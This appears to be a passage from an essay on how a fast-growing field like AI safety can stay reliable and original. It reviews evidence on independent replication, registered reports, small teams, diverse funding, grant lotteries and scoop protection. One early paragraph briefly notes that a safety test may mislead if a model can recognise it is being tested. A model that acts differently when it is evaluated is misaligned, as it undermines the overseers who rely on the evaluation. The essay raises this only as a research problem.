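frmsaul hopes that automation will free people for the work that resists scoring. Whether it does depends on how many of them move. Suppose 60 of a field's 100 researchers work on problems with a score and 40 on problems without one, and AI makes the first group five times as productive. If nobody moves, the share of the field's work that goes to unscored problems falls from 40 per cent to 12. To keep it at 40 per cent, about 37 of the 60 would have to switch. They would be giving up work in which they had just become far more productive, and the pivot penalty suggests that many would do less well at first.

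One of the unscored problems is whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Researchers could test part of this by developing a technique on older models and trying it on the next one released. They would get a score after some delay, but only for a small step up in ability. The score would be much weaker evidence about a model far more capable than any that exists, or one that could recognise the test.

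## What has helped growing fields stay open and careful?

In the comments on Woods's 2022 essay *Two reasons we might be closer to solving alignment than it seems*, Woods and a commenter agreed that some ways of organising a field would let it take in many more people than others. The commenter added that growth would reduce innovation unless people deliberately protected whatever had made innovation possible. Neither described a better way to organise the field.

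Researchers have evidence on several measures that might help, but most of it comes from biology and psychology, and almost none from fields growing as fast as AI safety. The evidence can show that a measure reduces some harm, but not that the measure would keep working in a field that doubles every three years.

### Independent teams

Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, asked whether findings are more reliable when the people who confirm them work separately. They examined 51,292 published claims, from 3,363 papers, that a particular drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene in human tissue. They checked these claims against a large set of experiments that robots had run on human cells. A claim counted as replicated if the experiments showed an effect in the same direction, so random guesses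 would be right about half the time.

The claims matched the robots' results 55.6 per cent of the time, or 60.4 per cent if we count only effects that held across different cells and doses. Two papers about the same claim agreed with each other far more often, 88.9 per cent of the time when they had no authors in common and 98.9 per cent when they did. A second paper from the same group therefore adds less evidence than it seems to.

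Danchev and colleagues then took the 2,493 claims that had support from more than one paper and held across conditions, and measured how far a few authors dominated the work on each. They used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs of authors) / (n² × x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of papers that author i wrote about the claim, n is the number of authors and x̄ is the average number of papers per author. Suppose four papers support a claim. If four separate pairs of authors wrote them, each author has one paper and G is 0. If one senior scientist wrote all four, each with a different junior colleague, the five authors have 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 papers, and G is 12 / (25 × 1.6), or 0.3.

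The odds of replication in the most centralised community in the data were 0.36 times those in the least centralised. For example, a claim with a 70 per cent chance of replicating in the least centralised community would have a chance of about 46 per cent in the most centralised. Among claims that many papers supported, the predicted chance of replication was about 45 per cent higher when the community was decentralised. A widely supported claim from a centralised community was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper.

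This is a correlation, and some of the causation may run the other way. When a claim is false, outside teams will often fail to confirm it, and they may not publish the failure. The only papers in its favour will then come from the original group, so the community will look centralised because the claim was false. Outside teams may also prefer to follow up effects that are strong and easy to find. Danchev and colleagues adjusted for how much each effect varied between experiments, which partly accounts for this preference but not for the unpublished failures.

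Independence also has a drawback, because people who have worked together before spend less time on coordination and, as Danchev and colleagues accept, produce more. The study didn't compare fast-growing communities with slow-growing ones. Growth could help by supplying more independent teams, or do harm if the newcomers all join the same few laboratories.

Alignment research has many organisations, but they don't always check each other's work independently. For instance, two influential tests of sparse autoencoders shared two authors. University researchers could provide more independent checks, since safety has become a very popular subject in computer science departments, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. But the article also describes some academics' distrust of the established safety community. Naomi Saphra, who works on interpretability at Harvard,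 compared it to the suspicion people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

### Accepting studies before the results are in

Independent teams can still mislead their field if they all publish only their successes. Registered reports are meant to prevent this. Researchers send a journal their hypotheses and methods before they collect or analyse the data. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results. The researchers then carry it out, and reviewers check that they followed the plan competently and explained any changes. More than 300 journals now offer the format, according to *Improving research on developmental psychopathology with Registered Reports* (Syed and Frankenhuis, 2025).

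Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers by checking whether the results supported each paper's first hypothesis. Tsai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports*, made the same comparison in sport and exercise science, where they found only ten registered reports. They also counted all the other hypotheses in each paper. *Registered reports: an early example and analysis* covers a parapsychology journal that tried a version of the format decades before other journals adopted it.

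| Field | What was counted | Positive in registered reports | Positive in ordinary papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | First hypothesis | 44% | 96% |
| Sport and exercise science | First hypothesis | 70% | 86% |
| Sport and exercise science | All hypotheses | 54% | 79% |
| Parapsychology | All statistical tests | 8% | 28% |

Chance could explain the gap for first hypotheses in sport science, but not the gap for all hypotheses.

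Registered reports have fewer positive results than ordinary papers, and at least in parapsychology, this is very probably not because researchers use them to test riskier ideas. There are very probably no psychic powers to find, so nearly all the hypotheses in both groups should be false. By the usual standard, about 5 per cent of tests would then come out positive by luck. The registered reports were close to that, with 11 positive tests out of 131, while the ordinary papers had more than three times the registered reports' rate.

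Registered reports could make research more careful but less original, which would be bad for a field short of ideas. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They judged the registered reports much more rigorous and about equally novel and creative. However, authors had chosen the format themselves, so it may have attracted more careful people, as Tim Errington, one of the study's lead authors, notes in the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that registered reports are associated with greater research rigor*. A randomised trial would settle this. Nosek (2022) proposed one in *NSF Science of Science proposal randomized trial of registered reports*, but its results don't seem to be public yet.

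Preregistration, or writing down a study plan in advance, seems to do much less. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones and found that the preregistered studies did not have a smaller share of positive results. Researchers often write vague plans or depart from them without saying so, as Pick, Takola and colleagues note in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*. Registered reports can have these problems too. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* covers an analysis in which only 15 of 92 published brain-recording studies, some of them registered reports, had fully followed their plans. But researchers writing a registered report have less reason to hunt for a positive result, because the journal has already agreed to publish.

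The main drawback of registered reports is the time reviewers spend looking at each study twice, which is a burden for a growing field with too few experienced reviewers. But authors don't have to take a rejected paper from one journal to the next, and Syed and Frankenhuis say there are no good data on which effect is larger. They also accept that the format may not suit purely exploratory work. For example, nobody could have registered the discovery of emergent misalignment, because hardly anyone expected it.

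Machine learning has tried the idea while growing quickly. After a small trial in computer vision in 2019, organisers held a workshop at NeurIPS 2020 whose reviewers judged proposals before anyone ran the experiments. In *The pre-registration experiment*, the organisers objected to using benchmark performance as a proxy for scientific progress, and they thought many groups were unknowingly repeating one another's unpublished failures. They considered the workshop a success and planned a second (*The pre-registration workshop*). The main conferences still judge finished papers, though, and there seems to be no comparison of results like the one in psychology.

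Alignment researchers don't seem to have adopted registered reports. The format would suit questions where they can name the right comparison beforehand, such as whether a sparse autoencoder detects harmful prompts better than a linear probe. It would be awkward for studies of the newest models, which companies may replace while the plan is still under review.

### Small teams and varied funding

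Some researchers recommend small teams to give a field more ideas, which more reliable results don't do by themselves. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. Work by small teams scored higher on the disruption index, while large teams tended to develop existing ideas. The difference appeared even between teams of one and ten people, according to The Conversation's *Want disruptive research?*. It also appeared when the same person moved between small and large teams, so different kinds of people joining them can't fully explain it.

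The dispute over the disruption index makes this result less certain. Large teams may score lower partly because they write longer reference lists, and small teams may score higher partly because they write more of the papers with no recorded references, such as obituaries and short comments. But Wu and colleagues found that small teams also drew on older and less popular work. This finding doesn't depend on the index, so it is better evidence that small teams look for ideas in different places.

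A large field can still consist of small teams, so Wu and colleagues' evidence for the advantage of small teams doesn't count against growth. They didn't test whether this advantage persists when a field expands quickly. One drawback of small teams is that some projects need many people or expensive equipment. Alignment research already has many small projects because fellowships such as MATS produce hundreds of them. Mentors usually choose the problems, though, so small teams may bring less variety than they would in other fields.

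What small teams work on also depends on who pays them. In UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, Evans argues that funders should behave more like venture capitalists than big banks, and support many small, largely disconnected efforts in the expectation that most will fail. Having several funders could have a similar effect. Suppose a good but unusual proposal has a 20 per cent chance of persuading any one funder. If five funders judge it independently, the chance that at least one of them says yes is

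1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

If all five funders rely on the same adviser, the chance is still 20 per cent. The same calculation applies to bad proposals, so more funders also make it more likely that somebody will pay for a harmful project.

Direct evidence on how the number of funders affects a field is scarce. The closest may be Azoulay and colleagues' finding that outsiders were less likely to enter a dead scientist's subfield when the scientist's collaborators controlled access to grants. This supports not letting one close-knit group control funding decisions, but it doesn't show how many funders a field needs, and the finding isn't specific to fast-growing subfields.

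Alignment research has added many organisations but still depends heavily on one philanthropic funder. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that grantmakers have held back young organisations, sometimes deliberately. *There should be more AI safety orgs* argues for starting more organisations, but accepts that joining an existing one is usually wiser because it provides mentoring and avoids the risk of running out of money or staff. New organisations may also turn out much alike. One commenter who had visited start-up programmes at large universities felt that they mostly encouraged people to conform and chase the same metrics.

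A funder can also run a partial lottery, in which reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder draws winners at random from the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded some exploratory grants this way since 2013, and the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany later tried something similar.

The case for lotteries depends on how well reviewers can tell good proposals from excellent ones. If grant reviewers resemble the NeurIPS reviewers of 2014, who could spot weak papers but not pick out the best ones, a lottery among acceptable proposals loses little and gives unfashionable ideas the same chance as fashionable ones. It can't help an idea that reviewers reject before the draw. There is little evidence yet on whether lotteries lead to more original discoveries, partly because funders have made few awards this way and research takes years to produce results.

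Alignment funders don't seem to have tried lotteries, but a fellowship with 18 applicants for every place could easily try one. Its selectors could draw lots among the applicants they find hardest to rank, then compare the winners with the losers a few years later. The comparison would show how much the fellowship itself helps people, which is hard to learn when the programme picks those who look strongest.

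### Making it less costly to come second

Races to publish first can make researchers careless, as Hill and Stein found in structural biology. Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021), in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, used a simulation to look for remedies. Their simulated scientists choose how much data to collect for each study. A larger sample gives a more reliable answer but takes longer to collect, which gives rivals more time to publish first. Later generations tend to copy the most successful scientists, much as laboratories do in Smaldino and McElreath's model. When most of the credit went to whoever published first, samples shrank over the generations, and stronger competition made them shrink further.

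One way to discourage rushing is to give more credit to the runner-up. Suppose a careful team has a 50 per cent chance of being first and a hasty team has a 90 per cent chance, and that coming first earns one unit of credit. If coming second earns nothing, the careful team expects 0.5 units and the hasty team 0.9. If coming second earns 0.79 units, those figures rise to 0.90 and 0.98, so teams have much less reason to rush.

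Hill and Stein found that scooped papers in structural biology receive 21 per cent fewer citations, which is the source of the 0.79 figure. Scientists believe the penalty is far worse, Hill explains in a Kellogg Insight article (2025). Telling them the real figure might reduce some of the haste with almost no effort. The journal *eLife* and the PLOS journals go further and offer "scoop protection", which lets researchers publish a finding that somebody else has just published.

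Another remedy is to require more work before each study starts. Suppose collecting data takes one day per participant. In 480 days, a scientist who uses 20 participants per study can finish 24 studies, while one who uses 80 can finish only six. If every study also needs 40 days of preparation, they can finish eight and four, so the scientist with smaller samples completes twice as many studies instead of four times as many. Registered reports add this kind of preparation because researchers have to write a detailed plan and get it through review. Limits on how many papers an author may submit also make small, hurried papers less attractive.

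AI has the opposite effect when it makes studies quicker to set up. If preparation took four days instead of 40, the hasty scientist's total would be 20 and the careful scientist's just under six, so the hasty one would again be about three and a half times as productive.

Tiokhin and colleagues also found that large rewards for negative results made matters worse. Very small studies usually find no effect, even when one exists. If journals rewarded negative results as generously as discoveries, researchers could succeed most easily by running many tiny studies. Publishing negative results could therefore backfire unless somebody checks the quality of each study, as reviewers of registered reports do before they know the result.

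These findings come from a model, and Tiokhin recalls in *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?* that one reviewer thought the main results "a bit inevitable given the assumptions of the model". The best real-world evidence for the general idea is probably Hill and Stein's comparison with structural genomics groups, which had less reason to race. It is still unclear whether scoop protection has made anyone more careful. The model also varies the strength of competition without making the field grow, so it predicts problems from growth only if growth brings more rivals to the same questions.

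Rewarding runners-up can reduce diversity. In Kitcher's model, selfish researchers leave crowded approaches to improve their chance of credit, so they have less reason to leave if coming second brings nearly as much credit. But the second team also provides the kind of independent confirmation that Danchev and colleagues found valuable. Scoop protection may therefore suit fields with unreliable results better than fields short of ideas.

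The main machine learning conferences tell reviewers not to mark a paper down because similar work appeared in the previous few months, so alignment researchers who publish there already have some protection against being scooped. That protection is brief and doesn't cover the forum posts where many alignment ideas first appear. Many alignment researchers also expect highly capable AI within a few years, so they would have a reason to hurry even if publishing second carried no penalty.
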